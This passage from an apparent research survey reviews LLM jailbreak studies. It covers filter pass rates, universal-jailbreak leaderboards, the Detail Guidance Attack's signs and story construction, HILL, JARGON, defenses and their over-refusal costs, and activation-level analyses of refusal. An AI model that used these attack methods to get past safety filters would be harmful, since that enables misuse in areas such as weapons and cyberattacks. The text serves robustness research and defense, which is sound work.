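The researchers explain the pass rates by dividing the attacks into two types. Conspicuous requests contain obvious signs of an attack, such as an instruction to ignore earlier guidance. Ordinary-looking requests resemble something a normal user might ask, such as a question about history. The past-tense attack and the two scenario attacks look ordinary, and the other five are conspicuous.

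The filter's explanations support this division. Qwen3 gave the developer-mode prompt a score of 0 and called it a known jailbreak technique. GPT-5 gave a past-tense request about extortion a score of 4 because it seemed to show academic interest.

Without the filter, the conspicuous attacks succeeded 44% of the time on average, and the ordinary-looking ones 42%. With the filter, the averages were 3% and 29%. An ordinary appearance therefore seems to help an attack get past a filter, but the results give little reason to think it helps against the target model itself. Across the eight attacks, the correlation between average pass rate and average success rate is only about 0.06.

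When GPT-4o was used as a filter, it let through 99 of the 100 safety-training requests because the claim about training staff made them look legitimate. It gave no harmful answers when it was the target of the same requests.

The researchers acknowledge that they found only an association between an attack's appearance and its pass rate. They defined the attack types after seeing which attacks passed, so the match between type and pass rate doesn't independently confirm the link. They also asked the 11 models to rate how closely each attack resembled normal requests, and attacks with higher ratings generally had higher pass rates. But the ratings and pass rates came from the same models, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgments.

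Whether an attack looks ordinary also depends on the model. The novel-writing scenario passed the filter every time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but only 1% of the time with GPT-5 and o3. Those two models treated it much like an obvious attack, but passed 73% and 86% of the past-tense requests. As models get better at detecting a common cover story, an attack that uses it could go from ordinary-looking to obvious without any change to its text.

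### Are newer models harder to jailbreak?

Newer models usually seem more robust to older attacks than earlier models in the same family. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 attacks, including DAN, DeepInception, CodeAttack, past-tense rewording and PAIR, on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful requests. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models.

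Part of this fall may come from how Huang and colleagues prepared the attacks. They used Llama 2 7B Chat or GPT-4o mini to help write the attack texts, and as the target for attacks that needed one. An adaptive attack such as PAIR normally revises its text for each new target. Huang and colleagues instead tested the newer models with texts that suited an older one, so these models may look more robust than they would against a fresh attack. This doesn't affect DAN, which is a fixed text.

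Some methods also scored far below the results in their original papers, because the judge required a complete answer to the original request. Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on small models than on large ones, because the small models could not follow the more complicated attacks and gave confused responses.

Comparisons between developers are less encouraging. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) proposes a new safety-training method and also reports results for five open models from 2023 and 2024 that were not trained with it. The table gives the success rates on harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, another common test set. The fixed templates are handwritten jailbreaks.

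| Model | No attack | Fixed templates | PAP | PAIR | FlipAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 18.5% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 39.0% | 5.2% | 31.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 47.1% | 2.9% | 32.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 10.6% | 7.5% | 27.0% | 61.0% |

The fixed templates added almost nothing on Meta's Llama models but succeeded nearly half the time on Google's Gemma 2 9B. This was true of Llama 2 even though it is the oldest model in the table, so its developer's choices seem to have mattered more than its age. The larger Gemma model was much more vulnerable to FlipAttack than the smaller one, which fits Huang and colleagues' observation about small models.

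Further training can remove most of this vulnerability. After Coalson and Hong applied their method, the fixed templates succeeded at most 1.2% of the time on any of the five models. FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

An attack's ability to adapt seems to matter more than its age. In *LJ-Bench*, Tseng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran up to ten attacks on 16 models, using 630 questions about 76 types of crime. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, so the results are not success rates. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini were the most robust GPT models overall, but both scored close to 5 under PAIR and TAP (Tree of Attacks), which repeatedly revise their requests. With one exception, the Gemini and GPT models scored at least 4.5 under these two attacks.

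Tseng and colleagues also found PAP nearly as effective as PAIR on the Gemini models, although PAP used only five persuasion techniques and no feedback. PAP never exceeded 7.5% in Coalson and Hong's results, but the two studies used different models, requests and measures, so their results don't contradict each other.

*To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) reran 12 older attacks, including DAN, DeepInception, PAP and FlipAttack, and found Anthropic's Claude 3.5 the most robust model it tested. The open models were generally easier to attack. Claude 3.5's resistance to the older attacks did not extend to the paper's new attack, which succeeded on it about 70% of the time.

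### The leading models of mid-2026

The broadest test of more recent models comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from published papers and online communities. The techniques include personas, role-play, unfinished documents and encodings. The researchers adapted them instead of copying known texts because they expected developers to have blocked the widely shared versions.

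They then tested 1,500 combinations of these techniques in June and July 2026. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. The requests covered five areas, with 72 in each: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosive weapons, and cyberattacks.

Timm and colleagues counted "universal" jailbreaks, meaning combinations that succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in one area. To save money, they first tried every combination on eight requests per area and dropped those that succeeded on fewer than four. They then tried the rest on 24 new requests, and used the full set only for combinations that succeeded on at least half of those.

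| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, chosen (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 |

Results vary widely between developers. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the tester's combinations were universal in at least one area, whereas none were on the Claude and GPT models. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker who already has their tools would spend an average of about $58 to find a universal combination by random search on Grok 4.5, and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

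Newer versions did not always improve here either. Ten of the tester's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. But in the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

Where this table shows zero, the attacks may still have worked on some requests. A combination that succeeded on 60% of the requests would not count, although an attacker might find it very useful. The automated judging also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a check against human labels. If it missed the same share throughout, a combination that really worked on 90% of the requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. This could hide some universal jailbreaks, but it can hardly explain a difference between 385 and zero.

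The results apply to the services that developers offer, which can include separate screening of requests and responses. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of protection. They chose weapons and cyberattacks partly because developers have put the most effort into preventing misuse in these areas. Models may be easier to attack on topics the test did not cover, such as fraud or harassment.

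It also left out adaptive attacks because of their cost. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic report that one adaptive attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, evaded the classifiers protecting Claude models almost every time. Claude's resistance to the older static attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would resist an attacker who can search for new ones.

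A successful jailbreak may also be more useful on a stronger model. Zhu and colleagues applied 28 jailbreaks to several Claude models and measured how much worse the models did on ordinary ability tests. Haiku 4.5, the weakest, lost 33.1% of its performance on average, and Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. These figures measure the loss in answer quality, not how often the jailbreaks worked.

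Timm and colleagues do not publish a separate success rate for each older family of attacks in FAR.AI's test, so it is unclear, for example, how often a persona alone would succeed on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the studies in this section tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September 2026, and none measured a distraction attack like Xiao and colleagues' by itself on any model from 2026.

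## What do detail-based attacks leave out, and what do they keep?

Detail-based attacks leave out the character, the order to ignore the rules, the encoding and the unrelated task that older attacks rely on. They still depend on scenario framing, response constraints and an auxiliary model, and they use a surprising amount of fixed wording. The main example is Detail Guidance Attack (DGA). *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* introduces DGA and compares it with the eight older attacks described in the previous section.

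### How Detail Guidance Attack works

DGA reduces a harmful request to a short phrase that names the activity. An auxiliary model then writes details about that activity, and the attacker sends them to the target model in a single message:

$$P_k = R(P_o), \qquad P_d = G(P_k; t), \qquad \text{response} = \text{LLM}(P_d \oplus P_i)$$

Here $R$ shortens the original request $P_o$ to the phrase $P_k$, and $G$ generates the details $P_d$, which can be of two types $t$. $\oplus$ joins the details to $P_i$, the text specifying what the answer should contain.

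In the signs version, the details are things a witness might notice if the activity were going on, and the attacker asks the target to infer what the activity involves. In the story version, the details are a first-person account by someone who came across the activity. The story ends with the question, so $P_i$ is empty.

In the bookshop, a customer using the signs version would describe how other readers reacted to the last chapter and ask what must have happened in it. With the story version, she would tell the assistant about walking in on a reading group arguing about the ending and ask what the argument was about.

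Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both the phrases and the details. It refused to shorten a few of the 720 test requests (fewer than ten), so GPT-4o shortened those. The attack sends one message per request and is not adaptive.

### How well did it work?

The researchers used the same 11 models, judge and filter as for the older attacks. These are the averages on MaliciousInstruct:

| Version | Success rate | Filter pass rate | Success rate with filter |
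|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 95.27% | 95.55% | 90.91% |
| Stories | 91.34% | 87.45% | 82.34% |

The older attacks averaged at most 61%, 75% and 43% on these three measures. DGA also had the highest average success rates on the other two test sets. The signs version averaged 93.82% on JailbreakBench and 97.22% on AdvBench, and the story version averaged 82.27% and 86.85%.

However, the story version was much weaker on three of OpenAI's models. The table compares it with the past-tense attack on AdvBench.

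| Model | Signs | Stories | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.42% | 71.15% | 74.07% |
| o3 | 98.08% | 46.73% | 70.93% |
| o4-mini | 85.58% | 63.65% | 67.59% |

The story version succeeded at least 93% of the time on each of the other eight models, but the past-tense attack from 2024 did better on these three. How detail-based attacks compare with older ones therefore depends on the version and the model.

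The signs version may do better here because its fixed text never names the activity, so the target has to infer it from the signs. The long-context study described earlier found safety-trained models less reliable when they had to infer a harmful goal. But the two versions also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test which difference matters.

The success rates also depend on the generous judge described earlier, which was given only the response. In DGA, the attacker asks what an activity typically involves, and a model could answer in general terms, as a crime-prevention leaflet would. In the signs version, the message also contains material the auxiliary model wrote. If the target repeats some of it, the judge's score can't reflect that the attacker already had that information.

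Separate harmfulness scores suggest that most of the answers went beyond general remarks. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages on the three test sets ranged from 3.92 to 4.62 for signs and from 3.98 to 4.68 for stories. The researchers did not score the older attacks this way, so they can't say whether DGA's answers were more harmful than the answers those attacks produced.

### Which features of older attacks remain?

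| Feature | Signs version | Story version |
|---|---|---|
| A character for the model | No | No |
| An order to ignore the rules | No | No |
| Encoding | No | No |
| An unrelated task | No | No |
| Fixed wording | Yes, around the details | Yes, at the end of the story |
| Scenario framing | Yes | Yes |
| Response constraints | Yes | Yes |
| An auxiliary model | Yes | Yes |
| A role for the user | Only a worried witness | Yes, such as a paramedic |

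The first four rows support the claim that DGA differs from persona, cipher and distraction attacks. The fifth row is less clear. The researchers contrast DGA with role-play and scenario attacks because it generates its details instead of using fixed templates. But the signs version inserts those details into a text that is otherwise the same for every request, so it is a kind of prompt template whose slot holds generated details instead of the request itself.

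The story version has less fixed text because the auxiliary model writes almost the whole message. But the auxiliary model always gets the same instructions, which require the same elements in every story and a set instruction at the end, so the stories differ in plot but follow one outline.

Both versions also restrict the answer to the activity and exclude the advice a cautious model might give instead. These restrictions resemble the response constraints Wei and colleagues tested, which ruled out the usual ways of refusing. DGA may therefore exploit competing objectives, as many older attacks do, even though its messages look more ordinary.

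### Does a role for the user help?

The story version gives the user an identity, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues' experiment suggests that claiming an identity may not help an attacker by itself. A newer study, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026), found that claiming a profession can even make models refuse more often. It tested four small open models on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound sensitive. In some runs, the user first claimed to be a defense lawyer or a legal counsel at a supreme court.

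Three of the four models refused significantly more often after these claims. Two of them, Gemma 4 and Apertus, refused more often after the claims than after an explicit instruction to ignore the content restrictions. The effect also appeared with real legal texts. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to process paragraphs from Swiss court judgments in English, the supreme-court claim raised its refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%.

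These results come from harmless requests to small models, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on large ones. Still, they make it unlikely that the user's role alone explains why the story version works.

A role might have a different effect when the prompt also describes a situation. In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) tested an attack in which the user claims to have noticed someone else's harmful plan and says they want to prevent it. The attack worked extremely well in scenarios where the user had a job with authority, such as police officer. Unlike Kucherenko and colleagues' prompts, these scenarios gave a reason for a person in that job to be asking.

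### Are the details responsible?

As the researchers acknowledge, DGA's success does not show that the details matter, because no experiment separates their effect from that of the framing and the constraints. To separate these effects, they would have to run the attack without each component, as Xiao and colleagues did for their distraction attack.

They also have no direct evidence that DGA's messages resemble ordinary ones. The resemblance ratings they report cover only the eight older attacks. The high pass rates are consistent with such a resemblance, but a filter could also let a message through for other reasons.

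The study's closest comparison is with the two simple scenario attacks, which have a framing but no generated details. They succeeded much less often than DGA, but their scenarios and instructions also differ from DGA's, so any of these differences could explain the gap.

*Red Queen* gives a better idea of what the framing can do without details written for each request. Jiang and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios with the help of a language model and inserted 1,400 harmful actions into each, which gives 56,000 test cases. The surrounding story was therefore the same for every action. Most of the scenarios are conversations, but the researchers also tested versions that put everything the user says into one message:

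| Model | Direct request | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64% | 64.73% | 82.08% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57% | 49.09% | 44.87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.93% | 20.36% | 68.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.79% | 36.84% | 19.79% |

Across all ten models, the single-message version succeeded about 32% of the time on average, compared with 4% for direct requests. The framing of a worried witness can evidently account for much of the attack's success on some models, even with a reusable story. DGA's story version succeeded 89% to 96% of the time on GPT-4o, depending on the test set. The details might explain the difference from 64.73%, but the requests, judges and instructions also differed.

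*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) reports a more controlled test. The researchers changed one feature of a request at a time, tried to keep the others the same, and sent 116 prompts to eight models before and after the change. Turning a request to do something into a question about whether it is acceptable raised refusals from 52% to 88%. Replacing the goal of misleading others with the goal of improving a document lowered refusals only from 44.2% to 41%, which could be due to chance.

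A more respectable purpose therefore made little difference in that study. But the models still recognized at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, whereas DGA is supposed to keep the target from recognizing the harm. Applying the same method to DGA would show whether the details do this.

### Learning-style questions

An attack can look ordinary without describing any circumstances. *A Simple and Efficient Learning-Style Prompting for LLM Jailbreaking* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HILL, which turns a harmful request into a question a curious student might ask. Its messages average about 25 words, compared with 81 for PAP, the persuasion attack. Luo and colleagues classify HILL as using no scenario, role, template, explicit command or feedback from the target.

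HILL still keeps some features of older attacks. An auxiliary model writes the questions, which ask for detailed explanations. In the main test, they all began with the same short statement of curiosity. To see whether this opening mattered, Luo and colleagues replaced it with other phrases, including references to fiction and history. Success rates changed only slightly, and some questions worked just as well with no such phrase. The framing seems to contribute little to HILL's success, although nobody has shown the same for DGA.

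Luo and colleagues tested HILL on 22 models with 50 AdvBench requests. They also tested PAP, which makes their study useful for judging DGA. DGA's eight baselines include no persona modulation, persuasion or distraction attack, so nobody knows whether DGA is better than those attacks. The table shows some of Luo and colleagues' results, with the average over all 22 models.

| Model | HILL | PAP |
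|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 84% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 98% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84% | 80% |
| Ernie 4.0 Turbo | 38% | 64% |
| o3 | 18% | 2% |
| Average of 22 models | 75% | 69% |

The older attack came within six percentage points of the new one on average. PAP could therefore have been a much stronger baseline for DGA than the developer-mode prompt, which rarely worked.

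These rates count any response without certain refusal phrases as a success. When Luo and colleagues also used GPT-5 as a judge on five models, HILL's rates were between 80% and 96%. The answers to HILL were somewhat more harmful than those to PAP. GPT-4 rated their practical usefulness at an average of 1.38 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 1.20 for PAP.

HILL suggests that an attack can succeed on many models without describing the user's situation in detail. The exception is o3, where HILL succeeded only 18% of the time and DGA's signs version succeeded 98% of the time on the full AdvBench set. DGA's details or constraints may matter more on that model. But the two rates are hard to compare because Luo and colleagues' refusal check also rejects any answer that mentions illegality near the beginning.

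### Substantiated expertise

Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Into the Gray Zone* that models have learned to discount a bare claim of expertise but still respond to signs of real expertise. They call the bare claim a "superficial persona", although it describes the user, not the model. Their attack opens the conversation with a genuine research paper and introduces the harmful request later, as part of the discussion.

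One of their experiments provides the best evidence that the content of the surrounding text matters. They chose eight harmful topics and found a paper related to each. They then tested every combination of paper and topic on three models, with a short discussion of the paper before the harmful question. A judge scored the responses from 0 (complete refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Averaging their published scores gives:

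| Model | Paper on another topic | Paper on the same topic | Paper on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

All the conversations followed the same format, so the higher scores for matching papers suggest that relevant context helps, which supports the idea behind detail-based attacks. But the last column shows that the context doesn't have to be written for the particular request. A single paper on jailbreaks, used for every topic, worked better on average than the matching papers.

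Context alone also seems not to be enough. Hung and colleagues measured Qwen3-8B's attention to the sensitive words in 20 harmful requests. Attention stayed high when a direct request followed the academic discussion, and fell only when they also reworded the request to fit the discussion. In the example they show, the model refused the direct request and answered the reworded one. If DGA works similarly, its instructions may matter as much as its details.

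The full attack, called JARGON, succeeded on 93% of the JailbreakBench requests with GPT-5.2 and on all of them with six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Those rates allow many attempts. With the published settings, each request can involve three retries of two conversations, each with about two attacking turns and eight versions of the message per turn:

$$3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 8 = 96$$

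With only one version per turn, the success rate on GPT-5.2 fell to 54% but stayed at 100% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Automated judging also gave higher success rates than human evaluation. In a check of 20 requests to GPT-5, the rates were 85% to 95% with three model judges and 65% with human evaluators. Hung and colleagues try to correct for this in their main results by having a model extract the relevant content before judging.

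Hung and colleagues do not directly compare substantiated expertise with a superficial persona. They give an example of the difference, but none of the five baselines in their main comparison relies only on a claim to be an expert. Their multi-turn attack also differs from DGA in too many ways for a comparison of the two to show how much a few details would add to a single message.

### Can a filter recognize the attack?

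General defenses did little against DGA. A reminder to answer responsibly lowered the attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash by less than three percentage points. Meta's screening model, Llama Guard 3, let through 86% to 100% of the requests. Another screening model, GA Guard Lite, let through almost all of the signs requests but only 58% to 69% of the stories.

The filter did much better when its instructions included a description of the attack. DGA's developers had GPT-4o write this description by identifying what some of their attack requests had in common. The table shows pass rates on MaliciousInstruct.

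| Filter model | Version | Without description | With description |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Signs | 65% | 15% |
| o4-mini | Stories | 53% | 8% |
| Qwen3 | Signs | 99% | 25% |
| Qwen3 | Stories | 100% | 23% |

When the filter had a description of the attack, pass rates ranged from about 4% to 28% across the three test sets. The description covers first-person scenes, urgency, professional roles and restrictions on the answer. These features stay the same from one request to the next, so generating new details did not make the attack unrecognizable. Prompt templates have the same weakness, although here the filter matches a pattern rather than an exact text. The researchers did not test whether the filter would still work if the framing changed.

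They also did not measure how often the filter blocks harmless requests. This matters because people who have really seen something alarming may write messages similar to the attacks. Suppose one in 1,000 such messages is an attack, and the filter blocks 85% of the attacks and 5% of the genuine messages. Out of 100,000 messages, it would block 85 attacks and 4,995 genuine messages.

Luo and colleagues measured how defenses against HILL affect answers to harmless prompts. Their most effective defense was an instruction to put safety before helpfulness. On average over nine models, it lowered HILL's success rate from 91% to 41%, but the models also answered fewer harmless prompts, 58% instead of 75%. Many of those prompts contained dangerous-sounding words, so the drop would probably be smaller for everyday requests.

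Hung and colleagues tried to avoid refusals by guiding the model towards a safe but helpful answer. This reduced JARGON's success rate on Qwen3-8B from 100% to 61%, but the same guidance made Llama 3 8B refuse everything. Training the models on safe answers worked without making them refuse everything, though JARGON still succeeded 66% of the time on Qwen3-8B and 74% on Llama 3 8B.

### Do people want answers to ambiguous requests?

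DGA's developers also surveyed 95 people about seven requests that could come from an ordinary user or an attacker. In one, the user asks about common scams to find out whether their parents have fallen for one. The researchers told respondents that refusing could turn away ordinary users and that answering could help malicious ones.

| Topic of the request | Inclined to answer | Neutral or unsure | Inclined to refuse |
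|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Fraud | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Gaslighting | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| Theft | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Cyberattack | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| Bomb making | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Pornography | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

People were more willing to accept an answer when the information could help the user avoid becoming a victim. They mostly wanted a refusal for bomb making, where the user's only stated reason was having heard a story. A protective purpose was not always enough, as with the pornography request from a parent who wanted to block websites.

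The survey supports the concern that blocking every ambiguous request would frustrate legitimate users, and 66.3% of respondents said a model had refused a legitimate request of theirs. But the survey's seven requests are short questions without the added details and answer restrictions of DGA messages, so it doesn't show whether people would mistake a DGA message for an ordinary query or want a model to answer one.

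## Do the families act on the model in different ways?

The families act on the model in partly different ways. Their attacks leave different traces in the model's internal activity, but the successful ones also seem to share an effect, probably a weaker signal to refuse. It is less clear whether the model still represents the request as harmful, and this may depend on the family. All the evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones, because the measurements require access to a model's internals.

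### Activations and directions

A language model splits its input into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, called an activation. Each layer updates these numbers using the preceding text, so the activation of the last token can carry information about the whole message.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. The first is high when the request is harmful, and the second is high when the model is about to refuse. A plain harmful request might have the activation (5, 4). Attack A changes it to (1, 1), which lowers both numbers. Attack B changes it to (5, 1), so the model still registers the harm but no longer refuses. Subtracting the plain request's activation gives a vector for each attack:

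$$v_A = (1,1)-(5,4) = (-4,-3), \qquad v_B = (5,1)-(5,4) = (0,-3)$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. These two vectors have lengths 5 and 3, so their similarity is

$$\frac{(-4)(0)+(-3)(-3)}{5\times 3} = 0.6$$

Subtracting A's vector from the activation under attack B gives (5, 1) − (−4, −3) = (9, 4). The refusal number is back at 4, so the model refuses. A's vector stops attack B even though only A hid the harm. If one vector works against several attacks, the attacks probably share a component, but they may still differ in other ways.

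In a real model, no single number has such a clear meaning. Researchers instead find a direction for harmfulness by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Lu and colleagues used the same method to find the Assistant Axis.

### Jailbreak vectors

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, calculated vectors like these for real attacks. They started with 352 harmful requests, four models and 25 types of jailbreak, mostly from Wei and colleagues, including personas, a developer-mode template, distraction attacks and GCG suffixes. For each type that worked well enough, they averaged the difference between the activations with and without the jailbreak, measured in a middle layer at the marker that ends the user's message.

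Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. To test whether this similarity mattered, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful examples of each type and subtracted one vector at a time while the model processed them. The table gives the share of these examples that still succeeded, averaged over all types, which would be 100% without intervention.

| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
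|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (AIM) | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| Developer mode | 1.2% | 3.9% | 0% | not tested |
| Distraction | 1.9% | 13.9% | 0% | 2.1% |
| GCG suffix | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Random | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

A vector from any one family stopped most attacks from the others. A random vector also stopped some, but partly by garbling the answers, whereas the jailbreak vectors mostly led to clear refusals. Adding the jailbreak vectors to plain harmful requests produced harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

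The vectors also worked across the two causes Wei and colleagues proposed, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The two causes may therefore be different routes to the same final step, in which the model fails to refuse.

But the families differed inside the model, where the activation differences formed a separate cluster for each type of jailbreak. On the two Vicuna models, related types also lay close together, with a persona prompt near prefix injection and the two distraction attacks near each other. This pattern was weaker on the other two models.

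### Does the model still register the harm?

Ball and colleagues then measured how far each jailbreak lowered the activation's similarity to a harmfulness direction. Successful jailbreaks lowered it considerably on most of the models, though much less on MPT 7B. "Distractors" and "poems" tended to lower it most. Both are distraction attacks, since they place the request among harmless writing tasks. Perhaps distraction hides the harm more than a persona does.

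The size of the drop did not match how often the attacks worked. On Qwen1.5 14B, one persona prompt succeeded 96.9% of the time with a fairly small drop, while the poems attack succeeded only 29.8% of the time. Ball and colleagues suggest that hiding the harm may not be the only way to jailbreak a model. But they measured the drop only on successful examples, and an attack that rarely succeeds could still rely on hiding the harm when it does succeed. The mismatch is therefore weak evidence about the cause.

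A later study questions whether they measured harmfulness at all. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two positions in the input of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. (A different group wrote *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*.) The first is the last token of the user's message. The second comes after the fixed markers that a chat program adds to the end of every message.

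At the first position, activations mainly grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model responded wrongly. At the second, they grouped by whether the model refused. Removing the markers lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% on Llama 3, and by smaller amounts on the other two models. The model apparently forms much of its decision to refuse while it processes the markers.

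This gives two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 on Llama 2. Adding either one to harmless requests could make the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, so that recognizing harm would lead to an affirmative answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed Qwen2's answer from "No" to the affirmative one, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is stronger evidence than the grouping alone, because the researchers changed the activations and observed a different effect for each direction.

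To apply this to jailbreaks, they measured how much closer an activation $h$ is to the average harmful request than to the average harmless one, over all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left[\cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h^l, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}})\right]$$

For example, if the two similarities average 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.3. A positive result counts as harmful. The table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that were still classified as harmful based on the models' activations.

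| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Prompt templates | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Persuasion | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

The suffixes stopped the models from refusing but rarely hid the harm. Persuasion hid it much more often, especially on Llama 2. Templates never hid it on the Llama models but hid it almost half the time on Qwen2, so the same family can act differently on different models.

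The figures for templates may be high partly because many templates contain openly rebellious language, which could make the whole message look harmful whatever the request. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would show how much of the signal comes from the request.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ball and colleagues measured "harmfulness" at the marker that ends the user's message, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this position mainly encodes refusal. If so, much of the measured drop may have been a drop in refusal. The jailbreak vectors would then transfer between families because subtracting any of them restores the refusal signal, as in the two-number example.

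Ball and colleagues partly addressed this problem by repeating the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over the whole message. Their conclusions were similar, but the drops were smaller on three of the four models. Their main result may therefore mix a large loss of refusal with a smaller loss of harmfulness.

The studies also used different models and overlapped only partly in their attacks. Both tested GCG and prompt templates, but only Ball and colleagues tested distraction, and only Zhao and colleagues tested persuasion. The persuasion results show that some jailbreaks hide harm from the model. It is unclear whether distraction does too, because neither study measured a distraction attack at the position where harmfulness is clearest. Most of the text in a distraction attack is harmless, which could also dilute the harmfulness signal at the end of the message even if the model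 had detected the harm earlier.

The separation would also explain why GPT-4o blocked nearly all the CodeAttack requests when used as a filter but answered most of them when it was the target.

### Signals from personas and scenarios

Persona attacks seem to add a signal of their own. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* identifies a persona direction with a cosine similarity of −0.30 to the refusal direction, so it is not just the opposite of refusal. When refusal was strengthened, the model often began to refuse but then went back into character and gave a harmful answer. Strengthening refusal further made the text degenerate. This explains why strengthening refusal and suppressing the persona together worked better than either intervention alone.

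The two directions were partly opposed in every non-transformer model tested, but similar in the transformers, which are the standard design. The result for one kind of model may therefore not apply to the other.

Scenario framing can also change how a model processes a request. In one experiment in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, the model refused every sampled request when the wording asked for action, but gave harmful answers to between 53.1% and 81.2% of the requests when it asked for analysis. Attention heads let a model draw on earlier parts of the text. When the researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from the action version into the analysis version, harmful answers fell by 43.8 to 59.4 percentage points. They fell by much less when the heads were chosen at random.

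This is causal evidence that particular parts of the model respond to the framing. The sample was probably small, because the published percentages are all consistent with 32 requests.

### Is loss of attention peculiar to distraction attacks?

Attention determines how much a model uses each earlier token when it processes the next one. If distraction attacks work as their name suggests, the model should attend less to the harmful request. But researchers have found the same drop in attention with other attacks.

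Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the share of attention that goes to the harmful request just before the model starts its answer. They divided the share during an attack by the share without one:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request with the attack}}{\text{attention to the request alone}}$$

If the request receives 40% of the attention on its own and 12% inside a jailbreak, for example, the rate is 0.3.

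The experiment used 100 harmful requests on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. As GCG improved its suffix, the median attention rate fell on all four models, from about 0.8 to about 0.3 on Gemma. The suffix was always 60 tokens long, so the fall did not come from adding more text.

Hu and colleagues also tested AutoDAN and many-shot jailbreaking, which puts many example exchanges before the request. They replaced varying amounts of the surrounding text, from none to all of it, with placeholders. The more of the real text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. However, meaningful text may draw more attention than placeholders even if it does nothing to jailbreak the model. Ordinary text of the same length would have been a better comparison.

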